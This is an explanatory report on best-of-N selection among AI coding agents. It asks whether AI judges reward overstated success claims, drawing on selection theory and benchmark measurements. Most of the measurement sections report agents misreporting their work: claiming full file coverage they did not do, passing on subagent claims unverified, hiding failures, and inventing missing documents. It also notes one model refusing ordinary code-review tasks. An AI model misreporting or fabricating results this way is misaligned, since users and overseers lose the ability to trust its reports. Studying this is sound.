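# Whether AI judges choosing among parallel attempts reward overstated claims of success

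## How a model picks a winner among several agents' attempts

Best-of-N selection is a way of getting better work from an AI system by having it attempt the same job N times, rank the attempts and keep the top-ranked one. Coding tools began to offer this in 2025, and in some of them a language model does the ranking. That model often has no sure way to tell whether an attempt works. It may read the agent's own account of the job, and agents sometimes claim to have finished things they did not. The model may then pick the attempt with the best write-up instead of the one with the best code.

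### Agents, orchestrators and judges

An agent is a language model that uses tools in a loop. It reads a request, takes an action such as opening a file or running a command, reads the result, and continues until it stops or hits a limit. The transcript is the full record of its messages, tool calls and tool results. Most agents end with a report, a short account of what they did and whether it worked, which may not match the transcript.

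For bigger jobs, an orchestrator, which can be a language model or a plain program, hands out work to subagents and collects their results. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, offers both kinds. In the ordinary mode, the model, Claude, decides turn by turn which subagents to start, and each result goes into its context window, the text a model can read at once. In a "dynamic workflow", Claude first writes a JavaScript program that starts the subagents and holds their results. Each subagent writes the result it returns, in prose unless the program requires a fixed data format.

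A judge is a language model that scores or compares attempts in order to choose one. Some best-of-N systems don't use one. In *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran up to 100 agents on tasks such as GPU kernels and formal proofs, where a verifier can score every attempt. A proof checker, for example, accepts or rejects a proof regardless of what the agent wrote about it. When answers are short and discrete, such as a name or a number, a system can also take a majority vote. *KARL* (2026), a paper on training search agents, discusses majority voting alongside best-of-N and treats voting as the natural choice for such answers. Neither verifiers nor majority voting work well for bug fixes in a large codebase, because two correct fixes seldom look alike and the test needed to check them may not exist yet.

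### From prompt to delivered code

Cursor is a code editor with built-in agents. *New Coding Model and Agent Interface*, the changelog for version 2.0 (October 2025), announced that users could run up to eight agents in parallel on a single prompt. Each agent works in its own copy of the code, either on a remote machine or in a Git worktree (a separate folder attached to the same repository), so they don't overwrite each other's files.

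Cursor's documentation page *Worktrees* illustrates the current feature with a task that runs the models Sonnet, GPT and Composer on the instruction "fix the flaky logout test". A flaky test passes on some runs and fails on others even though the code hasn't changed. *Replacing 12K LoC with a 200 LoC Skill*, a talk by Gomes (2026) about rebuilding the feature at Cursor, describes how such a task proceeds. A parent agent starts one subagent for each model, and each subagent creates a worktree and makes its changes there. The parent waits for all of them to finish, then compares the implementations, criticises or grades them, and shows the user the comparison, preferably in a table. The user picks a winner, whose code reaches the main copy only when the user commits or applies it. The user can also ask the parent to merge pieces of several attempts (Cursor, 2026), in which case no single attempt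 wins.

An earlier version, Cursor 2.2, left less to the user because by mid-December 2025 it had an automatic judge. Once all the agents had finished, the judge marked one attempt as the winner and attached a comment explaining why. When users on the company's forum asked how the judge chose, a Cursor employee replied that it "analyzes the logic behind each proposed solution and explores the codebase" to confirm that the solutions are correct, and that it does not specifically optimise for code size, style, architecture or cost. The employee did not say whether the judge also read the agents' reports.

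In version 3, released in early April 2026, Cursor replaced that selector with the parent agent. Gomes says the parent judges far better because it has more context on what each subagent did. The new feature also uses about 40 lines of instructions, while the old one took perhaps 4,000 lines of code. How the parent weighs a subagent's claims against its code therefore depends largely on the model in use at the time.

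Claude Code can choose among attempts without a human, using a pattern that Anthropic's *A harness for every task* (2026) calls a tournament. N agents attempt the same task by different approaches, and a judging agent compares the results in pairs until one is left. The article also describes two habits of Claude that could affect the choice. "Agentic laziness" is stopping partway and declaring the job done, for instance after 35 of the 50 items in a security review. "Self-preferential bias" is a tendency to prefer its own findings when asked to check them. To counter both, Anthropic splits the work among agents with separate context windows. This keeps a judge from grading work it remembers doing, but it may do less to correct preferences the judge shares with the other agents because they are the same model. According to Anthropic's *Introducing dynamic workflows in Claude Code*, dynamic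 workflows can also have agents try to refute one another's results, so a tournament need not be the only check.

OpenAI's *Command line options*, the reference for its coding agent Codex, lists an equivalent setting, labeled best-of-N, that runs one to four attempts in the cloud but doesn't select a winner automatically. The company's announcement, quoted in the forum thread *Codex generates multiple responses simultaneously*, left it to users to "pick the best approach". Google Cloud's *Ideate with Idea Generation agent* describes an agent that generates proposals, enters them in a tournament and ranks them by criteria the user sets. These proposals are ideas, so there is no completed work for the agent to misreport. Google's Deep Think generates several solutions in parallel and revises or combines them before answering, InfoQ (2025) reports.

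In several of the best-known products, a person still makes the final choice. A judge's comment or table can influence that choice, and someone who asked for eight versions of a patch may not want to read them all.

### What the judge sees

Judges differ in the evidence they see. A judge may see the product, such as the changed code or the final state of a web page. Boasting cannot change the product much, though an agent can leave flattering comments in its code. Test results are better evidence if someone other than the agent chose and ran the tests. If the agent merely pastes in a line about passing tests, the judge is still relying on the agent's report. The transcript contains tool results that the agent did not write and that can contradict its report, but it is long, and the relevant line may be one among thousands. Some systems shorten it first. Vaughan (2026), in *Scaling Test-Time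 Compute for Agentic Coding*, describes research in which a system summarises each attempt before selecting one. A summary can remove exaggerations, or the evidence against them. Finally, a judge may see the agent's report, which is quick to read but almost entirely under the agent's control.

*REASONINGBANK* (Ouyang, Yan and colleagues, 2025) describes a memory system for web and coding agents and includes the instructions used for best-of-N selection on web tasks. The judge, which is the same model as the agent, must "select the single best trajectory that most effectively and efficiently solves the task", where a trajectory is the sequence of steps in one attempt. For each step it receives a number, the action, and the agent's reasoning before the action. It then weighs progress towards the goal, efficiency, pointless loops, the severity of errors and overall quality, which includes "clarity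 of strategy, and coherence". A click is hard to fake, but the listed inputs include nothing from the website, so the judge must infer whether the click helped from the agent's reasoning at the next step.

The same paper contains a stricter prompt for labelling one attempt at a time as a success or a failure. With this prompt, the judge also gets the final state of the page. For tasks that change content or navigate to a page, the instructions add: "No need to consider the bot's response." They cannot add that for questions that ask for information, because the judge has to evaluate the response itself, including any exaggeration in it.

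The plainest request for confidence comes from Xu, Tian and Jiang (2026), in *A Two-Tier Perspective on Inference-Time Parallelism in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*. Their system draws several attempts at a question from GAIA, a benchmark of tasks for general assistants. A judge gives each attempt a score S(a, τ | q), where q is the question, a the answer and τ the transcript, and the system delivers the attempt with the highest score. The judge marks three things from 0 to 2:

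| Dimension | 0 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer definiteness | No usable answer | Indirect or incomplete | Directly adoptable |
| Evidence strength | None valid | Partial or weak | Clear support |
| Reasoning consistency | Severe contradiction | Mostly consistent, with gaps | Fully consistent |

Under equal weights, a wrong answer can get all six points if it is stated firmly and the judge misses the error behind it. A right answer that includes "probably" and a note about a source that would not load might get four. The rubric can be defended on the grounds that GAIA questions have definite answers, so an evasive reply is less useful, and that an unsupported claim should lose the two points for evidence. The danger is that a transcript may appear to support an answer when it does not.

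### How it decides

Xu and colleagues score each attempt without reference to the others. The Claude Code tournament compares attempts in pairs, and the ReasoningBank prompt shows the judge the whole list at once. This choice could affect whether the judge rewards overstatement. A judge that sees one attempt alone has no other attempt to check an inflated claim against. When the judge sees attempts side by side, an honest one may expose the inflated claim, for example by documenting a bug that its rival declared absent, but it may also just seem less confident than its rival.

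Anthropic writes that comparative judgment is more reliable than absolute scoring, but gives no figures. *Scaling Test-time Compute for LLM Agents* (2025) compared methods for choosing among agents' attempts and found that judging the whole list worked best. The two recommendations are largely compatible, since judging pairs and judging lists both involve comparison. Neither is specifically about exaggerated reports.

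The timing of the choice also matters. Xu and colleagues tried waiting for every attempt before choosing, judging as soon as enough valid attempts had arrived, and delivering the first valid one. An attempt was valid if it did not crash and its answer and transcript were well formed. Delivering the first valid attempt needs no judge, but it favors fast runs, which is a problem if agents tend to stop early and claim success. On GAIA's easiest level, two variants of this method got 36% and 39% correct, compared with 43% for the single-run system they started from. On the harder levels, the results differed little. Judging helped more, but its best result on the easiest level was 57% correct, even though at least one attempt was right 70% of the time.

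### Three reports on one failing test

In a hypothetical example, three agents each try to fix the flaky logout test described earlier. The test is flaky because the page sometimes redirects before the session has closed. Afterwards, an engineer runs the test 200 times on each agent's version. The results are the reference outcome for checking the judge's choice.

Agent A makes the page wait for the session to close, runs the test 50 times and reports exactly that. Its version passes all 200 runs. Agent B puts a two-second delay into the test, runs it once, and reports that it has fixed the root cause and seen 100 clean runs. Its version still fails now and then. Agent C tries two changes, keeps seeing failures, and reports that the test still breaks about once in 20 runs, which the engineer confirms.

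B's attempt is a false success, meaning that it failed but B reported that it succeeded. C's attempt is an honest failure. B's report is also an overclaim, meaning that the agent's own transcript contradicts it, because B reported 100 runs and the transcript shows one. Either fault can occur without the other. If B had written only that the test passed when run, the attempt would still have failed, but the transcript would have supported the report. If A had claimed 100 runs after doing 50, its report would have been an overclaim even though its fix was correct.

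*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) measures how often agents misreport the extent of a file review. It defines its categories a little differently, using "overclaimed" only when the agent explicitly states that it covered every file and "omission" when the agent doesn't mention a gap. It counts both as misleading.

The false acceptance rate is the share of failed attempts that a judge calls successful. If B and C both failed and the judge accepts only B, the rate is one in two. A judge that accepts both A and B might still rank A higher, so the rate does not determine which attempt wins. Calculating it also requires a yes-or-no verdict on each attempt, which pairwise comparison does not produce.

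If the judge has only B and C to choose from, its choice doesn't change the number of correct deliveries, because both attempts fail. The choice still matters a great deal to the user, who gets a broken fix either way, but with a warning if the judge picks C and a claim of 100 clean runs if it picks B.

### A fixed pool and a pool that learns

Whether a judge favours attempts with confident, long or exaggerated reports over correct ones may depend on whether the agents stay the same.

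The selection effect is the difference between what gets delivered when a judge picks from a fixed pool of attempts and what a random pick would deliver. With A, B and C in the pool, a random pick would deliver B's false success one time in three. If a judge chose B in half of repeated trials, the share would rise from 33% to 50% without any agent behaving differently. A judge that checked transcripts well could bring it close to zero. We therefore can't tell from false successes among the winners whether the judge favours them unless we also know how many were in the pool.

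The adaptation effect is the change in agents' behaviour once being chosen affects their training, instructions or memory. A judge's slight preference could matter little in one contest but a good deal after thousands, if each round makes the favoured style more common. Cursor's feature, as Gomes describes it, ends with the user's choice. Gomes does mention that Cursor was adding tasks of this type to its own model's training, but this was to teach the model to stay inside its worktree, not to please a judge.

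ReasoningBank saves lessons from past attempts for use in later tasks. After each task, a judge labels the attempt a success or a failure without seeing a reference outcome. The same underlying model then writes up to three short lessons on why the attempt worked or what to avoid, and the system adds them to a store without pruning. When a new task arrives, the system finds the most similar past task and puts its lessons into the agent's instructions. The lessons concern strategy rather than the wording of reports, so a boastful style does not enter the store directly. But if the judge mistakes a failed attempt for a success, the system stores its method as one that works. Ouyang and colleagues list this dependence on a judge as a limitation, since its labels may be noisy when tasks are ambiguous.

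## Theory of selection when some reports are inflated

A judge that does not favor overstated claims will still tend to pick attempts it has overrated, because it chooses the highest of several imperfect scores. Decision analysts worked this out long before anyone ran AI agents in parallel. The same arithmetic applies when inflated reports cause part of the error in the scores.

### The optimizer's curse

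Suppose an analyst estimates the value of several options and recommends the one with the highest estimate. Smith and Winkler (2006) showed in *The Optimizer's Curse* that even if the estimates are unbiased, meaning their errors average out to zero over many cases, the recommended option will on average be worth less than its estimate. An option can rank first because it is good or because the analyst overestimated it, so choosing the highest estimate favors overestimated options.

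On average, the highest estimate overstates its option's true value most when the options are equally good. With three such options and independent, normally distributed errors, the excess averages 0.85 standard deviations of the error. It averages 1.03 with four options and 1.54 with ten.

*Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) gives a short proof that doesn't assume normal distributions, by comparing the chosen option with the truly best one. The best option's true value is at least as high as the chosen option's, but its estimate is no higher. The chosen option's error, meaning its estimate minus its true value, must therefore be at least as large as the best option's error. Because the estimates are unbiased, the best option's error averages zero, so the chosen option's error must average zero or more.

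Luck matters less when the options differ more. With three options spaced one standard deviation apart, the analyst picks the best one 73% of the time and the expected disappointment falls to 0.54. Smith and Winkler's 2006 paper gave this figure as 0.22, but they corrected it in 2007 after learning of an error in their simulation.

The option with the highest estimate can still be a good choice, but it is a mistake to take the estimate as accurate. In best-of-N selection, the winning score will usually overstate how well the job went, even if every agent reports honestly.

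### How much of the winner's lead is exaggeration

Let the judge's score for an attempt be the sum of three parts:

score = quality + exaggeration + noise

Quality is what the user wants. Exaggeration is the extra credit the judge gives because the report oversells the work. Noise is everything else, such as random variation between runs of the judge. Assume that the three parts of the judge's score vary independently across attempts at the same task and that each is normally distributed.

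The winner's lead over the average attempt then divides among the three parts in proportion to their variances. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, prove this for quality plus a single error term. Among attempts with a given score,

expected quality = mean quality + (score − mean score) × Var(quality) / Var(score)

The judge chooses on the score alone, so the formula also holds for the winner. Replacing quality with exaggeration or noise in the formula gives the share of each.

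Suppose there are eight attempts, quality has a variance of 1, and the two kinds of error together also have a variance of 1. The standard deviation of the score is then √2, or about 1.41. The highest of eight normal draws is about 1.42 standard deviations above the mean, so the winner scores about 2.0 above the average attempt. Quality accounts for half of the score's variance, so the winner's quality is only about 1.0 above average. A perfect judge would have picked an attempt about 1.42 above average. If exaggeration accounts for half of the error variance, it also adds about 0.5 more to the winner's score than to the average attempt's.

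Exaggeration changes which attempt the judge picks only when some agents exaggerate more than others. If every agent exaggerates by the same amount, every score goes up equally and the same attempt wins.

Averaging many scores for each attempt removes noise but not exaggeration, so the user gets better work with a more inflated report. In the illustration, removing all the noise raises the winner's quality advantage from 1.0 to 1.16. The winner's extra exaggeration also rises, from 0.50 to 0.58, because exaggeration now makes up a third of the variance in scores instead of a quarter.

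Buvanesh, Rouissi and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Test-Time Compute for Self-Evaluation*, found a similar pattern when models repeatedly ranked their own solutions to math, coding and puzzle problems. They split the ranking errors into variance, where the order changes from one judging to the next, and bias, where the judge keeps putting a wrong solution above a right one. Extra judging generally reduced the variance, while the bias fell at first and then levelled off. They extrapolate that bias would account for 91% to 99% of the error as the amount of judging grows. These judges compared solutions to problems, not agents' accounts of their work, so the bias need not come from overstated claims. But an overstated claim that misleads the judge every time would also produce this kind of bias.

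The normal model also makes a prediction that researchers can check. A judge should capture a share of the possible gain equal to the correlation between its scores and true quality, as long as the correlation covers attempts at the same task. In the illustration the correlation is 0.71, and 0.71 × 1.42 gives the 1.0 found above. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, tested five judges on chatbot responses to 500 prompts:

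| Correlation within a prompt | Share of possible gain captured |
|---|---|
| 0.70 | 69% |
| 0.47 | 44% |
| 0.42 | 48% |
| 0.27 | 24% |
| 0.23 | 19% |

The fit is good for such a crude model, though it can't show how much of the judges' error was exaggeration.

Smith and Winkler's Bayesian remedy for the curse combines each estimate with prior expectations, which pulls high estimates down. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper on the theory of rational agents, suggests that this remedy may make the curse the easiest kind of selection error to beat. The remedy does less for a judge choosing among attempts. If the judge discounts every score by the same rule, the order stays the same, and the user gets the same winner with more modest expectations. To pick a different winner, the judge has to know which reports are inflated. In Landesberg's data, rescaling the scores without changing their order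 raised the judges' correlation with the reference labels across the whole dataset by about 23% on average, but the share of the possible gain that the judges captured hardly changed.

### Goodhart's law

Choosing an overrated winner is a mild case of Goodhart's law. The economist Charles Goodhart wrote in 1975 that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The better-known version is that when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure.

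In the normal model, the measure never collapses. A higher score always goes with higher expected quality, so the winner is better than a random pick on average. Gao and colleagues found worse in experiments with reward models, which are models trained to score responses as people would. A large reward model stood in for the truth, and smaller ones learned to imitate it from comparisons that it had labelled. The team then used a small model to pick the best of n responses and checked the winner's score from the large one. As n grew, this true score rose and then fell. It followed the curve

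true score = d(α − βd), where d² = log n − (n − 1)/n

with α and β depending on the small model. Larger judges had a smaller β, and so a gentler decline.

Independent normal errors can't produce a decline. Gao and colleagues attribute it mainly to extreme selection, which turns up responses unlike those in the judge's training data. If longer answers were usually better in training, for example, the judge may keep preferring longer answers even when the extra length no longer helps. For eight attempts d is only about 1.1, while the experiments went up to 60,000 responses, where d is about 3.2. This kind of decline is therefore probably less of a concern when choosing among eight patches than in training, which can raise d much further. Gao and colleagues saw the same rise and fall when they trained models by reinforcement learning. They also warn that their curves may not hold for models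 that can deliberately manipulate the judge, which theirs were too weak to do.

More training data for the judge helps, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, prove in a simplified model that the best achievable gain grows roughly as the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Their experiments, with between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, fit that curve closely. If the gain were exactly proportional to this quantity, the 500-fold increase in data across that range would increase the gain by about 40%.

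The distribution of the errors matters too. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) studies a measure equal to the goal plus a discrepancy. Normally distributed discrepancies do little harm. But if extreme discrepancies are much more common than extreme quality, higher scores can go with lower quality among the top scorers. Agents' reports could fit this pattern if most were modest and a few made wild claims. A rubric with a fixed maximum, like the six-point one Xu and colleagues use, at least limits how much an overstated claim can raise an attempt's score.

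### A judge that believes every claim of success

The normal model suits work whose quality varies by degree. A bug fix usually either works or doesn't, so a simpler hypothetical example fits it better.

Suppose each attempt is independently correct with probability 0.3. Agents report all their successes truthfully but also report half of their failures as successes. On average, 30% of attempts are correct, 35% are failures reported as successes, and 35% are admitted failures. The judge discards the admitted failures and picks at random among the rest, because it can't tell true claims from false ones. If every agent admits failure, the judge delivers one of the failed attempts.

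With four attempts, there is a 1.5% chance (0.35 to the fourth power) that all of them are honest failures. Otherwise, the judge picks from a group in which 46% (0.30/0.65) are correct. The chance of delivering a correct attempt is therefore 45% (0.985 × 0.46).

| Attempts | Correct delivery | False success delivered | Correct delivery if agents admitted all failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 35% | 30% |
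| 4 | 45% | 53% | 76% |
| 8 | 46% | 54% | 94% |
| No limit | 46% | 54% | 100% |

Selecting among four attempts here beats making one by 15 points. With honest reports, four attempts would have reached 76%, so the false claims lower the result by about 30 points. Attempts beyond the fourth add almost nothing.

This judge favors false successes and correct attempts equally. Both are about one and a half times as common among the winners as in the pool, because they displace attempts that honestly report failure. Selection therefore makes the chosen attempt more likely to be correct, but it makes users much less likely to be warned when that attempt has failed. About 3% of the judge's failed picks come with a warning, compared with half under random selection.

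### Acceptance rates and the ceiling on accuracy

Real judges reject some correct work and see through some false claims. Let p be the chance that an attempt is correct, t the share of correct attempts that the judge accepts, and f its false acceptance rate. For a judge that picks at random among the attempts it accepts, Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, derives the exact chance of a correct delivery from N attempts:

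(tp/s) × (1 − (1 − s)^N), where s = tp + f(1 − p)

Here s is the share of all attempts that the judge accepts. The right-hand factor is the chance that it accepts at least one, which quickly approaches 1 as the number of attempts grows. The other factor, tp/s, is the share of accepted attempts that are correct, and accuracy cannot exceed it however many attempts there are. In the example, t is 1 and f is 0.5. This value of f is plausible, since language-model judges in Iyengar's data accepted 51% of wrong answers to a set of math problems and 93% of right ones.

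For a given p, the ceiling depends only on the ratio of f to t. If the two rates are equal, the judge does no better than a random pick. A judge of this kind does worse than random, and favours overstatement over correctness, only if f is larger. That could happen if agents with working fixes listed their doubts and the judge rejected their work because of them. With t at 0.5, f at 0.7 and p at 0.3, the ceiling is 23%, below the 30% success rate of a single attempt. With the same p, a ceiling of 90% requires a judge that accepts failed work less than about 5% as often as correct work.

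Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, found such ceilings with unit tests as the judge. They generated hundreds of solutions to each problem in HumanEval, a coding benchmark, kept those that passed its original tests, and checked them against a much larger set of tests. Among the solutions that passed the original tests, those from weaker models were more often wrong. Some models could therefore never match a single attempt by GPT-4o, however many times they tried. Unit tests check the code and not a model's claims about it, so the ceiling can occur without exaggeration, and inflated reports are only one of several things that can raise f.

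Their paper also models tasks of unequal difficulty, using values observed for Llama 3.1 8B. Easy tasks make up 58% of the total. The model solves them in 87% of its attempts, compared with 13% for hard tasks. The tests accept every correct solution and a quarter of the wrong ones. The formula above gives a ceiling of 96% on easy tasks and 37% on hard ones. When the tests reject the first attempt, the chance that the task is hard rises from 42% to 83%, so a solution that passes on a later attempt is less likely to be correct. From the third attempt on, a passing solution is more likely to be wrong than right.

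This matters most when delivering a wrong solution does real damage. In tests on actual solutions, Stroebl and colleagues assumed that delivering a wrong one did four times as much harm as delivering a correct one did good. The best number of attempts was then five or fewer for all four models, even if computing was free. When they assumed greater harm, the best number could be zero.

A judge's false acceptance rate also depends on which model's work it judges. Iyengar found that HumanEval's original tests passed 1.5% of the wrong solutions from Vicuna-7B, a weak model, and 31% of those from GPT-4o. This is consistent with Stroebl and colleagues' findings, because GPT-4o's wrong solutions are harder to catch but so rare that they remain a small share of what passes.

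### Copying the winners

In a simple illustration of the adaptation effect, 10% of agents exaggerate, a judge is 1.5 times as likely to pick an exaggerator as an honest agent, and each new round of agents copies the winners of the last. The preference is easy to miss in a single contest, because an exaggerator wins about 14% of the time instead of 10%. But the ratio of exaggerators to honest agents starts at 1 to 9 and grows by half each round. Exaggerators become the majority in the sixth round and make up 86.5% of agents after ten, a ratio of about 58 to 9. If the judge were only 1.05 times as likely to pick an exaggerator, their share would be 15% after ten rounds and would take about 45 rounds to reach half.

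The judge that believes every claim of success creates a much stronger incentive to exaggerate. In the four-attempt example, a failed attempt wins 38% of the time if it claims success and about 1% of the time if it admits failure. Suppose some agents admit all their failures while others, equally able, claim success in half of theirs. The judge accepts 30% of the honest agents' attempts and 65% of the exaggerators', so the ratio of exaggerators to honest agents more than doubles each round. Honest agents would slowly lose ground even if they were correct 60% of the time, twice as often as the exaggerators.

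As exaggeration spreads among equally able agents, the accuracy of selecting among four attempts drops from 76% to 45%. If agents reported every failure as a success, accuracy would drop further to 30%, the success rate of a single attempt, because the judge could no longer use the reports to distinguish successes from failures.

Developers do copy winners in at least one way. Stroebl and colleagues point out that developers train many reasoning models on solutions that a verifier has accepted, and that these can include false positives. They suspect that this limits how good the resulting models can get, but they did not test it. Such training could spread exaggeration only if the examples included the agents' reports or whatever habits produce them. Simulated competitions offer more direct evidence on whether agents adapt.

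### Where these models go wrong

A judge with decisive evidence, such as a test it can run to settle the matter, doesn't need the agent's claims, so f is close to zero and the ceiling nearly disappears. Such a judge might also mark down agents that it catches lying. If exaggerators were 0.8 times as likely to win as honest agents, their share in the copying example would fall from 10% to about 1% after ten rounds. If no one copies the winners, there is no adaptation, only the selection effect in each contest.

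Attempts at the same task are also less independent than the examples assume. Llama-3-8B-Instruct solves an average problem in Iyengar's set of 128 competition math problems 27% of the time. If every problem were equally hard, ten tries would produce at least one correct answer 96% of the time. They actually do so 61% of the time, because the model almost never solves 44 of the problems. Using a different model helps less than one might hope, because models tend to fail on the same problems.

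When the outcomes of attempts are correlated, selection can increase false successes without delivering more correct work. Suppose, in the earlier example, that agents always succeed on 30% of tasks and never on the other 70%. Four attempts then deliver correct work 30% of the time, just as one attempt does. On the impossible tasks, there is a 94% chance that at least one of the four agents claims success, and the judge will pick such a claim. False successes therefore rise from 35% of deliveries to 66%.

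Judges also make some of the same mistakes. In Iyengar's data, a third of the wrong answers to one set of math problems fooled at least six of the eight judges. Using the majority vote of nine judgments instead of one lowered the ceiling for 61% of those problems, because the vote reinforced errors that most judges made. On a set of hard science questions, the same change raised the ceiling for 86% of the questions.

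Finally, exaggeration may be correlated with competence, positively or negatively. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) formalises Goodhart's law without assuming that the goal is independent of the discrepancy between it and its measure. That assumption matters in the normal model. With eight attempts again, no noise, and a variance of 1 for both quality and exaggeration, the winner is 1.0 better than average if the two are unrelated, 1.2 better if their correlation is 0.5, and 0.7 better if it is −0.5. If exaggeration also has three times the standard deviation of quality, a correlation of −0.5 makes the winner about 0.3 worse than a random pick.

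Among attempts at a single task, how inflated a report is and how good the work is seem more likely to be negatively correlated, because an agent has more to exaggerate when its fix failed than when it worked. Across different agents, the correlation could easily be positive if the more capable ones also write more confidently. Settling this requires data on both what agents claimed and what they actually did.

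## Measurements of how often agents overstate their success

OverclaimBench, a benchmark that the research group Tara Research published in September 2026, gives agents long but feasible reviewing jobs and compares what they reported doing with their tool calls. Agents usually left part of the job undone and seldom admitted it.

### Unfinished reviews

The benchmark in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* has five tasks, each requiring a one-page brief on a folder of files. Three tasks involve code: a security audit, a cloud infrastructure review, and a go/no-go check before a software release. The other two are a review of mathematical proofs and a plan for a software team's next round of work. The folders hold between 100 and 519 files, few enough to fit in the context window of every proprietary model tested. The prompts don't pressure agents to look successful,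 and they ask each agent to explain how it scoped its review.

Twelve models attempted each task 20 times. Eight proprietary models ran in their makers' command-line tools, and four open-weight models ran in Claude Code. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused the three code tasks, which left 1,140 runs.

To measure coverage, a program searched each transcript for lines that appear in only one file. A file counted as touched if at least one such line appeared in a tool result shown to the agent or one of its subagents. This standard is generous, since 18% of the runs that touched every file still read less than half of the lines. When a run missed a file, a judge model, Claude Opus 4.8, compared the agent's report with the list of untouched files.

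Agents left at least one file unread in 67.9% of runs. Of these 774 incomplete reviews, 52.8% explicitly claimed full coverage, 27.5% did not mention the gap, and 19.6% disclosed it. The benchmark counts the first two groups, together 80.4%, as misleading. When the team had the judge repeat each verdict eight times, all eight agreed for 91% of the reviews. Most of the disagreement was over whether a report overclaimed or only omitted the gap, so the 80.4% figure is more reliable than the split between the two groups.

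Most of each model's incomplete reviews were misleading, from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6-luna. Only 10% of Grok-4.6's incomplete reviews falsely claimed full coverage, but another 66% didn't mention the gap. In one extreme case, Claude Sonnet 5 opened only one of the 240 proofs but reported that it had read all 240 in full. In another run, GPT-5.6-terra accurately reported that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules", but it had opened only 136 of them.

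The agent covered every file in 366 runs and falsely claimed to have done so in another 409. At least 53% of its claims of full coverage were therefore false, so a judge that reads only the reports can't rely on them.

The rates apply to demanding reviews, though, not to agents' work in general. The team chose large folders and scattered the evidence across files partly because simpler folders did not reliably produce overclaims. It also refined the tasks mainly by testing them on Claude Opus, which may have biased the results against Anthropic's models.

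### Whether false claims go with worse work

Before running any agents, the team planted between one and four defects in each folder, such as a fraud alarm that someone had switched off. The share that a review missed is a measure of its quality:

| Coverage and report | Planted defects missed |
|---|---|
| Touched every file | 32.4% |
| Left files unread and did not mention it | 42.0% |
| Left files unread and claimed full coverage | 58.2% |
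| Left files unread and disclosed it | 76.8% |

Runs that overclaimed missed defects at about 1.8 times the rate of runs that touched every file. Runs that disclosed a gap missed the most, partly because disclosures were more common in the proof review, where the defects were hard to spot even for agents that had read the relevant files.

A judge that trusted claims of full coverage might therefore do slightly better than chance. If every agent that touched all the files said so, a random pick from the reviews that claimed full coverage would miss 46% of the defects, compared with 50% for a random pick from all the reviews. A random pick from the reviews whose agents had touched every file would miss 32%, so the false claims remove most of the benefit of trusting the true ones. This calculation is rough because it pools five tasks of unequal difficulty, while a real judge chooses among attempts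 at one task.

Two runs of Claude Opus 5 on the release check show that the review that finds more defects can also be the one that overstates its work. In one run, the agent opened 175 of the 221 files, found three of the four defects, and reported that it had read all 221, "not a sample". In the other, it opened 167 files, found two defects, and reported that it had read about 100 files in full and only searched the rest for particular problems. A judge that picked the first review would tell the user about one more defect but would also falsely assure them that the 46 unopened files had been read. The team selected these runs as clear examples, so they may not be typical.

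### Requiring subagents

Splitting a big review among several subagents is one way to get through more files. The team tested this in a separate experiment of 1,200 runs on three Claude models and three versions of GPT-5.6. The prompt told the agent to use subagents in half of the runs and forbade subagents in the other half, but was otherwise the same.

| | Subagents forbidden | Subagents required |
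|---|---|---|
| Average share of files touched | 86.9% | 97.3% |
| Planted defects reported | 49.9% | 69.6% |
| Incomplete reviews, out of 600 | 342 | 195 |
| Misleading share of incomplete reviews | 80.7% | 93.8% |
| Misleading share of all reviews | 46.0% | 30.5% |
| Reviews that disclosed a gap | 66 | 12 |

Delegation greatly improved the work. It also reduced the total number of misleading reports, because more reviews were complete. But among the reviews that were still incomplete, an even larger share had misleading reports. This increase came from the Claude models, since the GPT-5.6 models already misled users in more than 90% of their incomplete reviews. Explicit false claims fell from 60.5% to 50.3% of incomplete reviews, so the increase came from reports that didn't mention the missing work.

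There are at least two possible explanations. The main agent may lack information about what its subagents skipped, and so have nothing to disclose. Or delegation may have completed the reviews in which the agent would otherwise have disclosed a gap, leaving incomplete the ones in which it would have given a misleading report anyway. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations, because the reviews left incomplete with delegation may differ from those left incomplete without it.

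In this experiment, a more capable model was roughly as honest about an incomplete review as a weaker one from the same family. The result gives little support to the idea that stronger agents exaggerate more.

Internal reports and preliminary measurements at Anthropic suggest that Claude Opus 5 "can relay claims from subagents to users without verifying them", according to a review included in the model's *System Card* (2026). The review was written by another model, Claude Mythos 5, which had access to many of the company's internal discussions and objected that a draft of the card left this evidence out. Anthropic called the review broadly reasonable and said it planned to study multi-agent settings in future, but it gave no rate for the behaviour. OverclaimBench can't supply a rate either, because Opus 5 left only six of its 100 delegated reviews incomplete.

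This habit could affect best-of-N selection where, as in Cursor, the model that receives the subagents' claims also compares their attempts.

### Jobs that agents cannot finish

Unlike OverclaimBench, *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses artificial obstacles. Its 200 tasks give the agent a broken file-reading tool, a file that lacks the answer, or a request to download a document that does not exist. An honest agent would report the problem.

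The title borrows a term from research on human organisations, where subordinates sometimes hide bad news from their superiors. In the paper, the superior is the user, not a managing AI. An agent counts as an upward deceiver if its report makes the task look successful when its transcript shows the task failed. This definition is very close to that of a false success, and it requires no evidence that the agent meant to deceive.

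Across 11 models from 2024 and 2025, agents did not report a broken reading tool in 62.5% of runs on average. They also failed to report the problem in 76% of runs when the file did not contain what the task needed, 72% when they had no download tool, and 61% when the file did not exist. In another set of tasks, the requested file was unreadable, but the same folder contained one with a similar name. Agents answered from the wrong file without saying so 54% of the time. In 45% of runs where the document to download did not exist, agents invented it and saved it on the user's machine without indicating that it was synthetic.

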